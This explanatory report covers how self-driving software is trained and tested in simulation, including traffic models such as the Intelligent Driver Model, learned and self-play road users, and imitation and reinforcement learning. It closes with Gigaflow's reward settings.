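# Driving AI trained in simulation, and the hidden gaps in simulated people and traffic

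## What is a driving simulator, and why do developers rely on it?

In work on self-driving vehicles, a driving simulator is a computer program that models a stretch of road, the vehicles and people on it, and how a car responds to its controls. Developers use it to train and test driving software without putting a real car in traffic. Waymo, the Alphabet subsidiary that runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports more than 200 million miles of driving in the real world and more than 20 billion in simulation, or roughly a hundred simulated miles for each real one. These figures are undated and self-reported, and a mile of empty simulated road adds as much to the total as a mile of crowded junctions.

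A self-driving system's driving policy chooses how to steer, accelerate and brake, given what the system perceives. The vehicle it controls is called the ego vehicle. The simulated road users around it are software models of drivers, cyclists and pedestrians, which research papers usually call "sim agents" or "traffic agents". A policy that merges ten thousand times in simulation is practising with these models, so the value of that practice is limited by how well they reproduce human behaviour.

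### One cycle of a simulation

A simulator advances time in small steps and repeats the same cycle at each step. One example is nuPlan, a research simulator that draws on about 1,300 hours of recorded driving. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works.

Suppose the ego vehicle has to move into the left lane ahead of a van. The cycle begins with the scene state, which consists of the position and speed of everything in the scene, along with the lanes and traffic lights. nuPlan takes the first state from a real recording. The simulator uses the state to give the policy an observation, which might include the van, twelve metres back in the next lane. The policy returns an action, which in nuPlan is a planned path for the ego vehicle. A low-level controller turns the path into motion, and the car edges left. For the same time step, a traffic model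 computes how every other road user moves. The van may brake, hold its speed or close the gap. The new positions and speeds form the next scene state, and the cycle repeats.

nuPlan runs ten of these cycles per simulated second for fifteen seconds, so one scenario takes 150. By the end the ego vehicle has merged, given up or hit something. Which of these happens depends on the policy's choices and also on how the traffic model moved the van.

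### Open-loop and closed-loop evaluation

This kind of simulation is closed-loop, because the policy's actions change what happens next. Open-loop testing uses no simulation. The tester shows the policy a recorded scene and measures how far the policy's plan differs from what the human driver did.

Open-loop testing takes little computing power and scales to very large archives of recordings, but it penalises sensible plans that differ from what the recorded driver did. If the driver changed lanes and the policy stays put, the policy loses points, though both choices may be safe. A more serious weakness is that the policy's mistakes don't affect the situations it faces next. A policy that drifts ten centimetres towards the kerb every second looks nearly perfect against any single recorded moment, but on a road the drift would add up. Hagedorn and colleagues cite earlier studies reporting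 that open-loop scores do not correlate with real-world driving performance.

Closed-loop scoring measures how well a system drives rather than how closely it resembles one driver. nuPlan combines progress along the route, time to collision and comfort into a score from 0 to 100. If the ego vehicle is at fault in a collision or leaves the drivable area, its score for that scenario can fall to zero.

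How fully the loop is closed depends on whether other road users react to the ego vehicle. The simplest way to move them is log replay, where each one follows its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle does. If the ego vehicle brakes a second earlier than the recorded car did, the car behind keeps to its recorded path and may hit it. nuPlan offers log replay as its "non-reactive" mode. In its reactive mode, the surrounding cars respond, by default using the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that sets a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference between their speeds. Newer traffic models learn their responses from recordings.

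Sources differ on whether to call log replay closed-loop. Researchers who work with nuPlan do, since the ego vehicle at least moves freely. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls it "open-loop simulation" and judges it insufficient, because the replayed traffic doesn't react to anything the car does. Both regard responsive traffic as the more realistic test.

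### Simulators that render sensor data and simulators that track objects

Some simulators produce what the car's sensors would record. The best-known example in research is CARLA, an open-source program that runs on a video-game engine. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) describes its simulated cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses), its changing weather and light, and its physical model of the vehicle. Developers can use this kind of simulator to test the whole system, from raw images to steering, and check, for example, whether the software detects a pedestrian at dusk. Systems that map camera images directly to a path need one to run in closed loop. Sensor-level simulation takes a lot of computing power because the program has to draw every frame.

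Object-level simulators track positions, speeds, lanes and signals without simulating camera images or lidar data. They give the policy this information directly, as if the car had already detected everything from its sensor data. Examples include nuPlan; Waymax, a research simulator from Waymo; and PufferDrive, which is designed for very fast training. Leaving out sensor data makes these simulators fast enough to run many scenarios and well suited to testing planning and interaction, such as when to merge and whom to yield to. They cannot test perception, so a policy with an excellent object-level score may still control a car that fails to detect a cyclist.

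The two kinds overlap, because many sensor-level simulators render their images from an object-level simulation. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes one such design, in which generative models produce synthetic camera and lidar data from a compact, structured description of the scene. The rendering does not affect how road users move, so if the object-level layer has a pedestrian step back when a real one would have kept walking, even a realistic video will show the pedestrian stepping back. Waymo (2026) presented its newer Waymo World Model as a source of camera and lidar data for events as rare as a tornado. The model also lets engineers set how other road users behave, but the announcement included no benchmark results, as The Decoder reported in *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios*.

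### Training and testing

Developers can use a simulator to train driving software, which changes how it drives, and to test it, which measures how it drives without changing it. Waymo uses closed-loop simulation for both, with a separate model, the Critic, that grades the driving. When simulation is used for both, a flaw in the simulated traffic can affect the training and also the test that should catch the flaw's effects.

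Two training methods dominate. Imitation learning adjusts a policy until its output matches what a human driver did in each recorded scene. It needs many recordings but, in its basic form, no simulator. Its weakness comes from the drift described above. Small errors carry the car into situations that the recordings do not contain, where the policy has nothing to copy and makes further errors.

Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. As in the merging example, the policy observes the state at each step, picks an action and receives the next state. It now also receives a reward, which might be positive for progress and sharply negative for a collision. Over many repetitions, training makes actions that led to high reward more likely. Developers do this in simulation because the policy starts out driving badly and has to learn how heavily collisions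 are penalised. Waymo reports that it trains its driving software with rewards and penalties in this way.

Whichever method produced the policy, it eventually has to drive on real roads. The sim-to-real gap is the difference between how it performs there and how it performs in simulation. A policy that collided in one of every thousand simulated merges but one of every hundred real merges would have a wide gap. Delavari and colleagues, who reviewed about a hundred papers on reinforcement learning in CARLA, list transfer to real roads among the field's unsolved problems.

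### Why road testing is too slow

Developers could avoid this gap by testing on real roads and counting crashes, but serious crashes are rare per mile driven. Americans drive nearly 3 trillion miles a year, and in 2013 there were 32,719 deaths on the road, or 1.09 per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show that it does no worse than human drivers.

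Their simplest calculation supposes a perfect record. Let R be the probability of completing one mile without a death; at the human rate, R = 1 − 0.0000000109. A car exactly as dangerous as the average human driver would then complete n miles without a death with probability Rⁿ. To claim with confidence C that the car is at least as safe as that, a tester needs n to be so large that such a record would be unlikely from a car at the human rate:

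Rⁿ = 1 − C, and therefore n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R).

For 95% confidence, ln(0.05) is about −3.0 and ln(R) is about −0.0000000109. Dividing the first by the second gives roughly 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

That is a lower bound, since it assumes no deaths. A single death raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to measure that rate to within 20%. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same hundred cars.

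More common events take far fewer miles to test. With a benchmark of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million injury-free miles are enough for the first test, and the hundred cars would cover them in two months. Developers can therefore learn a good deal about injuries and minor crashes from road testing before a system goes on sale, but very little about deaths. They also keep changing their software, and after each change its safety is in question again.

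Fleets have grown a great deal since 2016. Waymo counts 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to the end of June 2026. That total is close to RAND's 275 million, but it does not show that the test is almost complete. RAND's figure requires a record free of deaths, whereas Waymo's published comparison groups fatal crashes with serious injuries. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reported in September 2026 that the company still has too few miles to separate them. Nearly all of those miles also came after the cars had begun to carry passengers, and RAND was concerned with what a developer could show before then.

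Besides being fast, simulation lets developers avoid testing an unproven system on the public, which Hagedorn and colleagues consider unsafe and unethical. It also lets them test rare events, such as Waymo's example of a car that suddenly cuts across three lanes of a freeway. A test driver might wait years to encounter this, but an engineer can simulate it in an afternoon and vary the speeds and distances.

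A simulated mile is still not equal to a real one. Kalra and Paddock listed simulation as one of several supplements to road testing, and they expected uncertainty to remain even if developers used them all. When their formula is applied to simulated miles, R is the probability of surviving a mile of simulated traffic. That is the number a developer wants only if simulated traffic is as dangerous as real traffic, and in the same ways. Waymo has driven billions of simulated miles, but it holds that there is no substitute for driving without a human in the car, which exposes situations that simulations "might unconsciously smooth over".

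### Where a simulator can be wrong

Errors can enter a simulation through the sensors, the car or the other people on the road. Simulated images or lidar returns may differ from what real devices would record, so software that works well on the clean simulated data can miss a pedestrian in low sun. The simulated car may grip or brake differently from the real one, and CARLA models wheel friction, suspension and centre of mass to keep that difference small. Simulated people may also yield, hesitate or push ahead where real people would not. The van in the merging example would have this problem if the Intelligent Driver Model controlled it, because cars driven by that model ignore vehicles in the next lane.

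Better graphics don't make a simulation behave more realistically. In a talk reported in Leftlane News' *Waymo reaches 10 million real-world miles, 10 billion in simulation* (2019), Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's chief technology officer, said fidelity is "not how good it looks. It's how well it behaves".

The rest of this report is mainly about errors in the behaviour of simulated road users, which are harder to check for than errors in images or physics. An engineer can measure a braking distance on a track or compare a rendered image with a photograph of the same street. A recording of traffic, however, contains only one response to each manoeuvre. It can show that a van driver slowed when the car ahead began to merge, but not what she would have done if the merge had started a second earlier.

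## How are simulated road users made to behave?

At every step, a simulator has to move the road users that surround the ego vehicle. *Adversarial and Reactive Traffic Entities for Behavior-Realistic Driving Simulation* (Ransiek, Reis and colleagues, 2024) describes what moves them as a function that turns a road user's observations into an action, much as the driving policy does for the ego vehicle. Developers get this function by copying a recording, writing rules, fitting a model to many recordings, or reusing the driving policy itself.

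A tester can mix these methods in one simulation, for example by letting a single car make its own decisions and replaying all the others. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers automated lane-keeping systems, defines test scenarios in which one vehicle forces an interaction with the vehicle under test.

### Log replay

Log replay needs almost no computation. With a recording made at ten frames per second, the simulator just copies each road user's next recorded position every tenth of a second. Ransiek and colleagues report that most simulators that can load real-world data use replay to rebuild the recorded scenes.

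The method's strength is that somebody really made every movement, including hesitations and mistakes that an engineer would not think to write down. The simulation stays realistic as long as the ego vehicle drives roughly as the recorded car did. Once it departs from that path, the other road users are still responding to the recorded car.

Ransiek and colleagues think that replay overstates how aggressive real drivers are, because replayed drivers never give way. But replayed people can also be too passive. If a pedestrian in the recording waited at the kerb for four seconds while a car went by, she will wait the same four seconds in the simulation even if the ego vehicle stops to let her cross. She will then set off, even if the ego vehicle has given up waiting and begun to move. Replay is therefore most accurate for a policy that drives like the recorded human, and least accurate for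 unfamiliar manoeuvres, where a tester has the most to learn.

### The Intelligent Driver Model

Rules let simulated drivers react. The best-known rule for cars is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, developed to study traffic jams on German freeways. The full formula is:

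acceleration = a · [1 − (v / v₀)^δ − (s* / s)²]

where s* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv / (2·√(a·b))

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| v | the car's current speed | 15 m/s |
| v₀ | the speed the driver would choose on an empty road | 20 m/s |
| a | maximum acceleration | 1 m/s² |
| b | comfortable braking | 1.5 m/s² |
| δ | exponent that sets how acceleration fades as v approaches v₀ | 4 |
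| s | gap to the car ahead, bumper to bumper | 60 m, then 6 m |
| s* | the gap the driver wants at this moment | calculated |
| s₀ | minimum gap when standing still | 2 m |
| T | time gap the driver wants to keep | 1.5 s |
| Δv | own speed minus the speed of the car ahead | 0, then 3 m/s |

The part 1 − (v / v₀)^δ describes driving on an empty road, where the car accelerates hard from rest and stops accelerating at its desired speed. The last term describes braking, which is weak when the actual gap is much larger than the wanted gap and grows with the square of the ratio of the wanted gap to the actual gap.

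If a car follows another at a distance of 60 metres and both travel at 15 m/s, the wanted gap is 2 + 15 × 1.5 = 24.5 metres. The speed term is (15/20)⁴, or about 0.32, and the braking term is (24.5/60)², or about 0.17. The acceleration is 1 − 0.32 − 0.17, or roughly 0.5 m/s². The car speeds up because the gap is larger than the wanted gap and its speed is below the target of 20 m/s.

Now a slower car begins to edge in from the next lane, only 6 metres ahead. A human driver would probably lift off the accelerator. The formula has no term for a vehicle in another lane, so the simulated car keeps accelerating at 0.5 m/s². When the slower car, travelling at 12 m/s, enters the lane and becomes the car ahead, the wanted gap jumps to 24.5 + (15 × 3) / (2 × √1.5), about 42.9 metres, and the braking term to (42.9/6)², about 51. The formula now gives an acceleration of about −50 m/s². *Enhanced Intelligent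 Driver Model to Access the Impact of Driving Strategies* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2009) uses 8 m/s² as the physical limit on braking, so a simulator with that cap would make the car do a full emergency stop.

If the slower car holds its speed, the follower can lose 3 m/s within 6 metres by braking at only 3² / (2 × 6) = 0.75 m/s². The IDM gives a much higher figure because its braking term is designed for the worst case, in which the driver ahead suddenly brakes to a standstill. As Kesting and colleagues point out, people normally trust that this won't happen, and often follow less than a second behind without crashing.

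Their revised model compares the IDM's braking with the braking needed if the car ahead keeps its present acceleration. Where the IDM's braking is far harder, the revised model stays near comfortable braking. With their recommended settings, it brakes at about 2.7 m/s² in the example above. In their own test, a car cut in 10 metres ahead while both cars were travelling at 80 km/h. The original model braked at the 8 m/s² limit, and the revised one at no more than 2 m/s². But the revision doesn't help before the cut-in is complete, because its inputs still describe only the car ahead in the same lane.

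Hagedorn and colleagues report that the IDM also brakes excessively in nuPlan's default traffic. Those cars also ignore attempted lane changes, so an ego vehicle merging among them never meets a driver who closes the gap to keep it out.

The IDM also leaves out human error. It has no explicit reaction time, and its designers intended it to be collision-free. *Agents for Traffic Simulation* (Kesting, Treiber and Helbing, 2008) explains that traditional traffic models assume rational drivers programmed to avoid crashes. Crashes in such simulations result from numerical instability or the geometry of the situation, and the paper warns that these crashes cannot explain or predict real ones.

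These limits make sense given the model's purpose. Treiber and colleagues built it for a single lane and compared it with speeds and flows from detectors on German freeways. They reproduced the main patterns of congestion, including stop-and-go waves, by changing one parameter, the time gap. This is good evidence about streams of traffic, but it provides little information about whether a particular driver will let another in. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues (2026) similarly write in *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* that rule-based models capture aggregate effects but struggle to reproduce how much individual drivers vary.

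Engineers can add some variety by changing the parameters. In their 2008 overview, Kesting and colleagues give a timid driver a time gap of 1.8 seconds and a desired freeway speed of 100 km/h, and an aggressive driver 1.0 second and 140 km/h. They also suggest varying each driver's values at random by about 20%. These settings make the aggressive driver follow closely and brake late, but they don't simulate distractions such as looking at a phone.

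### Lane changes and other decisions

The IDM moves a car only along its lane. For lane changes, simulators often pair it with a rule called MOBIL, short for "Minimizing Overall Braking Induced by Lane Changes". MOBIL uses the IDM to calculate the cars' accelerations before and after a possible lane change, then checks two conditions.

The safety condition protects the driver who would end up behind. After the change, that driver must not have to brake harder than a set limit, typically about 4 m/s². The incentive condition asks whether the change is worthwhile:

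own gain in acceleration > p × (neighbours' total loss in acceleration) + threshold

The politeness factor p sets how much weight the driver gives to the affected neighbours' losses relative to her own gain. At 0 she considers only her own progress, and at 1 she weighs both equally. The threshold prevents lane changes for trivial gains.

The cut-in above fails MOBIL's safety condition by a wide margin, because the car behind would have to brake at 50 m/s². At those speeds, MOBIL would allow the lane change only with a gap of about 20 metres. MOBIL drivers therefore do not make tight cut-ins, and a policy that trains among them will not encounter one unless an engineer scripts it. Kesting and colleagues present it as a merit that MOBIL excludes lane-change crashes, which is reasonable for studying traffic flow.

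Other decisions need further rules, such as whether to stop when a traffic light turns amber. The 2008 overview models an amber light as a stationary car and uses the IDM to calculate the braking needed to stop. A car 50 metres away at 50 km/h would need about 3.6 m/s². It stops if the engineer has set the braking limit at 4 m/s² and drives on if the limit is 2 m/s². Hagedorn and colleagues note that rule-based traffic needs such case-by-case logic for signals, right of way and every manoeuvre, which in their view makes it infeasible to cover driving broadly.

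### Models learned from recorded traffic

Instead of writing rules, developers can fit a model to recordings, usually by imitation learning. *SMART* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2024) does this with a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models. It predicts the next half-second of movement, much as a language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word).

Wu and colleagues build a vocabulary of movements by cutting the recorded paths into half-second pieces, grouping similar pieces and keeping a representative of each group as a token. One token might mean "7 metres straight on" and another "6 metres, drifting left". Hagedorn and colleagues used 1,024 motion tokens when they added SMART to nuPlan.

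The program then rewrites each recorded drive as a sequence of tokens. From the car's starting position, it picks the token that ends closest to where the car really was half a second later. It picks each following token from the position it has just reached, rather than from the true one, so later tokens can correct earlier rounding errors. The program also divides the road map into tokens no more than five metres long.

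The transformer then learns to predict the sequence. For each road user, it combines that user's earlier tokens with the nearby pieces of road and the movements of others within 50 metres, and outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Suppose a recorded van driver slowed down when a car began to merge ahead of her. If the model gave the token for that movement a probability of 0.6, the training penalty is −ln(0.6), about 0.5. If it gave the token a probability of 0.1, the penalty is about 2.3. Training adjusts the network to lower the total penalty, which pushes its probabilities towards how often recorded drivers made each movement in similar situations.

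Wu and colleagues also train the model to recover from its own mistakes. They sometimes replace the closest token with another that is nearly as close. This puts the car slightly off its recorded path, and the model has to predict a movement that brings it back.

To run a simulation, the program draws one token for each road user at random, according to the probabilities. It moves everyone, adds the new tokens to the history and repeats. If the van has a 60% chance of braking, a 30% chance of holding its speed and a 10% chance of closing the gap, it will close the gap in about one merge out of ten. Since each round starts from everyone's latest position, the van can respond to the ego vehicle before the merge is complete. Wu and colleagues report that each step takes less than 15 milliseconds to compute.

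Small choices in the set-up can undo some of this realism. Hagedorn and colleagues always select the most probable token, so that repeated tests give the same result. The van would then brake every time, and the driver who closes the gap would never appear, even though the model gives that behaviour some probability. In their version, each car also follows its token for half a second before the simulator runs the model again. A simulated driver may therefore react to a sudden swerve up to half a second late, a delay set by the software rather than by measurements of people.

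Diffusion models instead start with random noise in place of the road users' paths and remove it over many passes until plausible paths remain. They generate several seconds of movement together, whereas SMART generates half a second at a time. To keep traffic responsive, the simulator has to keep generating new paths as the ego vehicle moves. Wu and colleagues, who propose a competing method, argue that diffusion models fail to capture how road users' future movements depend on one another. This seems inconsistent with their own description of one diffusion model, MotionDiffuser, as modelling the joint movements of several road users.

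### What the recordings leave out

A learned model gets its knowledge of behaviour from recordings, which contain very little danger. Wu and colleagues note that public datasets typically cover a few hundred hours of driving in particular cities. nuPlan is larger, with 1,300 hours, or about 32,500 miles at an average of 25 miles per hour. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used as a benchmark, 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, the expected number of injuries over that distance is 0.025. Even with ten other vehicles in view the whole time, the expected number stays well below one.

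Near-crashes are more common than injuries, but they still make up only a tiny share of the half-seconds in an archive. The basic training method gives a half-second of a near-crash no more weight than a half-second of steady cruising, so a model can score well overall and be wrong about most emergencies. Developers can't easily record more near-crashes, because collecting data on abnormal driving is dangerous for the drivers, as Li, Wu and colleagues point out in *Diverse Human Driving Vehicle Simulation in Background Traffic for Autonomous Driving Tests*.

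Reactions to unusual vehicles are scarce for another reason. In nuPlan, an expert human drove the recording car, so nearby drivers were responding to expert driving. A policy in training might stop halfway through a merge, or creep into a junction and freeze. If nobody in the archive ever faced that, the model has to extrapolate from the most similar situations. Its simulated drivers may react in a way that looks natural, but there is no way to tell from the recordings whether people would do the same. People may also behave differently around a car with nobody at the wheel, which recordings of human-driven cars can't show either.

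Li and colleagues try to simulate the missing drivers without recording them. Their program, HDSim, takes a competent driving model and distorts what it perceives, using a language model to turn a description of a driver into specific distortions. For an "aggressive" driver, the car ahead seems further away than it is, and for a drunk driver, straight lane markings appear curved. In CARLA, this traffic exposed up to 68% more failures in the systems under test than conventional traffic did. But the distortions come from the language model's general knowledge of psychology, not from measurements of drunk drivers, so the figure doesn't measure how often such failures would occur on a road.

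### Copies of the driving policy

Developers can also use copies of the driving policy to control the other cars, without relying on recorded behaviour. At each step, every copy receives its own view of the scene and chooses its own action. In this method, called self-play, the copies learn together by reinforcement learning.

Copies can react to anything and aren't limited by the length of a recording, so they produce many situations that no archive contains. Developers can make them drive differently by giving each copy its own acceleration limits or by penalizing some copies more than others for collisions, and can hide each copy's settings from the others.

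The copies lack a connection to human habits. A typical reward covers reaching a destination without a collision, but not flashing one's headlights to let someone out or deciding who goes first where parked cars have narrowed the street. The copies may settle on a convention of their own, perhaps that the faster car always goes first. It would work well among the copies even if no human driver followed it.

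### Pedestrians and cyclists

Models designed for cars do not transfer well to people on foot. The IDM describes a car's position along a lane and the vehicle ahead of it, but a pedestrian can turn on the spot or step off the kerb anywhere. Crowd researchers have their own rule-based models, such as the social force model, which Péter Molnár and Dirk Helbing published in 1995. Helbing also co-developed the IDM. In the social force model, walkers are attracted to their destination and repelled by walls and other people.

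Driving simulators have often used simpler methods for pedestrians. Some replay recorded pedestrians, while others use a script that sends a pedestrian across the road on a fixed path, at a crossing or elsewhere. A rule similar to the IDM may adjust the walking speed, but the pedestrian does not notice a car, hesitate and turn back. Cyclists may be missing altogether or move like small cars. Models such as SMART can learn how both groups behave from recordings, but the gaps in those recordings carry over.

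Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SHRED*, set out to replace these stand-ins. The team, from the simulation company Applied Intuition and the University of California, Berkeley, published the work in October 2026. It trains vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists together by self-play, without recorded paths to copy. The closest earlier system, Gigaflow, gave all three the same bicycle-like way of moving, and in its published evaluation a scripted rule controlled the pedestrians. In SHRED each group has its own controls and its own rewards:

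| | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the policy controls | changes in forward and sideways acceleration | walking speed and turning, with a separate "stop" action | acceleration and steering angle |
| Basic speed limit in the simulator | 20 m/s | 3 m/s | 10 m/s |
| Special rewards and penalties | rewards for keeping to the lane; double penalty for hitting a pedestrian | penalty for being on the road outside a crossing; penalty for walking too fast | bonus for riding near the edge; looser lane-keeping |

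The three groups use the same parts of the neural network to process the scene and separate parts to choose their actions. Pedestrians start on crossings or at the roadside and receive a new goal each time they reach their current one. Training can therefore include busy crossings and streams of mixed traffic that are rare in recordings.

These pedestrians react, but only in the ways the designers allowed. They cannot walk backwards, so someone who has stepped off the kerb and sees a car coming has to turn round before returning to it, which takes about 1.6 seconds at the maximum turning rate. They also cannot run faster than 3 m/s, so the simulation cannot show a child sprinting after a ball.

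The rewards also limit how pedestrians behave. A pedestrian earns 1 point for reaching a goal and loses between 2.5 and 10 for spending five seconds on the road away from a crossing. Most goals are across a marked crossing or further along the same kerb anyway. How often these pedestrians jaywalk therefore depends on numbers the designers chose, not on a count of real jaywalkers. In a collision, the pedestrian loses between 0.5 and 2 points and the car that hits her loses at least 4, although a real pedestrian has more to lose than the driver.

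Chang and colleagues tested SHRED on the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores how closely simulated road users match recorded ones. On the 2023 edition, SHRED scored 0.631 and Gigaflow 0.619. On the 2024 edition, SHRED scored 0.721, against 0.686 for a version in which cars, pedestrians and cyclists shared the same controls and rewards. Surprisingly, cars gained the most from having their own controls and rewards, rising from 0.699 to 0.742. Pedestrians rose from 0.708 to 0.724 and cyclists from 0.668 to 0.672. A refined version of SMART, which unlike SHRED learns from recordings, scored higher overall at 0.752.

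To test whether better pedestrians and cyclists produce a better driving policy, the team also trained a second policy with scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. They then ran both policies on InterPlan, a set of difficult simulated scenarios that includes jaywalkers and construction zones. On the official 80 scenarios, SHRED scored 67.5 and the other policy scored 54.2. On a larger set of 335, where difficult interactions are less frequent, the scores were 70.1 and 66.7. Simulated pedestrians and cyclists seem to affect what a policy learns, but the experiment changed the pedestrians and added the cyclists at the same time, so it cannot separate the two effects.

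In a further test, as the researchers increased the number of pedestrians from 64 to 1,024, more of them walked in groups and in the same direction, although no reward encouraged this. This is weak evidence of social behaviour, because the test compared them with pedestrians frozen in place, and people who walk along the same few pavements will often end up close together and facing the same way.

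Chang and colleagues acknowledge that customs missing from the simulator or the rewards, such as the finer points of right of way, may never emerge from self-play. They have not yet tested whether a policy trained among SHRED's pedestrians and cyclists drives better on real streets.

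## How is a driving policy trained in simulation?

Developers train driving policies among simulated road users in two main ways. They either start with a policy that copies human drivers and correct it in closed-loop simulation, or train a policy from scratch by reinforcement learning. Systems that drive from camera images often combine the two, because trial and error with images takes a lot of computing power.

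### Imitation and covariate shift

Policies trained to copy recorded drivers drift off course because of covariate shift, which means that the situations they meet when driving differ in distribution from those in their training data. Suppose the recorded drivers always kept within 30 centimetres of the lane centre. On a bend, the policy steers a little wide and the car ends up 40 centimetres out. The policy has no examples of driving from there, so its next steering command is less reliable and may take the car to 60 centimetres.

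Errors can accumulate quickly once the car reaches situations that the recordings don't cover. As a rough example, suppose the policy has a 0.1% chance of an error at each step of a 150-step nuPlan scenario. If the recordings still cover the situation after every error, we would expect 150 × 0.001 = 0.15 errors. In the worst case, the first error takes the car outside the recordings and the policy then errs at every remaining step. For an error probability ε and T steps, the expected number of errors is then about ε·T²/2, or 11. Doubling the length of the drive doubles the first figure but roughly quadruples the second. Real policies do better than the worst case because they recover from many small errors.

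More recordings don't solve the problem, because competent drivers seldom get into the positions from which the policy has to recover. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from simulation. Two versions of one driving model started close to the edge of the road. The version that had only copied human drivers steered back too little and left the road. The other, which had trained in closed loop, slowed down and returned to its lane.

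### Correcting a copied policy

One remedy is to create the missing examples. *SIMSCALE* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2025) takes a recorded scene and puts the ego vehicle on a different path, which leaves it up to 2 metres to the side of its recorded position or 20 metres ahead or behind. Simulated cars react to it using the IDM, and the program renders what the cameras would see. It then adds a path for the policy to copy from the new position, either a human one that leads back towards the recorded drive or one from a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene.

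Tian and colleagues trained three kinds of camera-based planner on a mix of these scenes and about 100,000 real ones. Scores rose by up to 8.6 points on a benchmark of difficult scenes and 2.9 on a broader one. The rule-based planner's paths were more useful than the human ones, although the researchers consider them less realistic.

Another remedy, Dataset Aggregation (DAgger), trains the policy on the situations its own mistakes lead to. The policy drives in simulation, and an expert labels each situation with the action the expert would have taken. The policy trains on those labels, then drives again and encounters new situations. A person could not label millions of moments, so the expert is usually another policy with better information, such as the exact position of every vehicle.

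Developers can also fine-tune a copied policy by reinforcement learning, which then starts from reasonable driving. *DriveZero* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares published nuPlan scores for planners including PlannerRFT, which was fine-tuned this way. On a set of hard scenarios with reactive traffic, PlannerRFT scored 72.2, while Diffusion Planner, a similar type of planner without this fine-tuning, scored 69.2. On a standard set with log replay, they scored 90.0 and 89.9 respectively. The planners may differ in other ways, so the score differences are only a rough guide to what fine-tuning adds.

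### Proximal policy optimisation

Reinforcement learning can also train the whole policy without any human driving to copy. The systems described below use proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that John Schulman and colleagues introduced in 2017. The example settings come from Gigaflow, a self-play system that Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built at Apple and presented in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*.

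PPO trains two neural networks. The policy assigns a probability to each possible action. The critic predicts the total future reward from the current situation, with later rewards counting slightly less. Gigaflow multiplies a reward by 0.999 for every 0.3-second step of delay, so a reward one minute away counts for about 82% of its value.

Training alternates between driving and updating. The policy drives for a fixed number of steps, choosing each action at random according to the probabilities it assigns. For each action, PPO calculates an advantage, which is the total reward that followed minus the critic's forecast. If the drive hasn't finished by the last recorded step, the critic estimates the remaining reward.

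Suppose the ego vehicle is trying to merge ahead of the van, and the policy has a 20% probability of easing off the accelerator. The critic forecasts a total reward of 0.60. The policy happens to ease off, the van passes, and the ego vehicle merges behind it for an estimated total of 0.85. The advantage is 0.85 − 0.60 = +0.25, so the update makes easing off more likely in similar situations. A negative advantage would make it less likely.

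One lucky merge should not change the policy drastically, so PPO limits how much it can gain from each update. For an action with advantage A, it maximises

min( r·A, clip(r, 0.8, 1.2)·A ), where r = new probability / old probability.

The clip function replaces any r below 0.8 with 0.8 and any r above 1.2 with 1.2. In the example, r reaches 1.2 when the probability of easing off reaches 24%, and raising the probability further doesn't increase the objective. If the advantage had been −0.25, lowering the probability below 16% would have had no further benefit. The limit is needed because the advantages come from the old policy's driving and may be wrong for a policy that behaves very differently. After a few passes over the data, the algorithm discards it and the updated policy drives again to collect more.

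Most driving is uneventful, and the critic soon predicts it almost perfectly. The advantages are then close to zero, so the policy learns very little from these steps. Gigaflow discards them, about 80% of the total, which more than doubled its training speed. In a shorter test run without this filter, the policy also levelled off at a lower score in CARLA.

### Gigaflow's world and rewards

Gigaflow is an object-level simulator that runs 38,400 worlds at once on eight graphics processors. Each world has up to 150 road users. The maps are distorted versions of eight CARLA maps, with 136 kilometres of lanes in total. Copies of one policy control every road user, from those the size of a pedestrian to large vehicles. Each copy receives the positions and speeds of up to 20 neighbours but not their destinations. It chooses among 12 actions, each a combination of changes in forward and sideways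 acceleration.

At the start of each episode, the simulator draws most of the reward weights at random for every road user:

| Event | Reward or penalty | Range of the weight w |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching a waypoint or the final goal | +1 | fixed |
| Collision | −(w + 0.1 × speed in m/s) | 0 to 3 |
| Leaving the road | −w | 0 to 3 |
| Crossing a stop line at a red light | −w | 0 to 1 |
| Harsh acceleration or jerk, at each step | −w for each limit exceeded | 0 to 0.1 |
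| Reversing, per second | −w | 0.00025 to 0.0075 |
| Moving forward along the lane, per second | up to +0.0025 | fixed |

The policy also gets smaller rewards for keeping to the lane and facing the right way. The Gigaflow paper's main text mentions a penalty for running stop signs, but the detailed definition covers only red lights. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen noticed this conflict when they tried to build on Gigaflow at the University of Tartu (*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, 2026).

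The random weights produce different kinds of driver. A driver with a collision weight of 3 loses 4 points for hitting something at 10 m/s, as much as it earns for reaching four waypoints. With a weight of 0, it loses only 1 point, the reward for a single waypoint. The policy takes these weights as an input, so developers can adjust them to get a cautious driver without retraining it.

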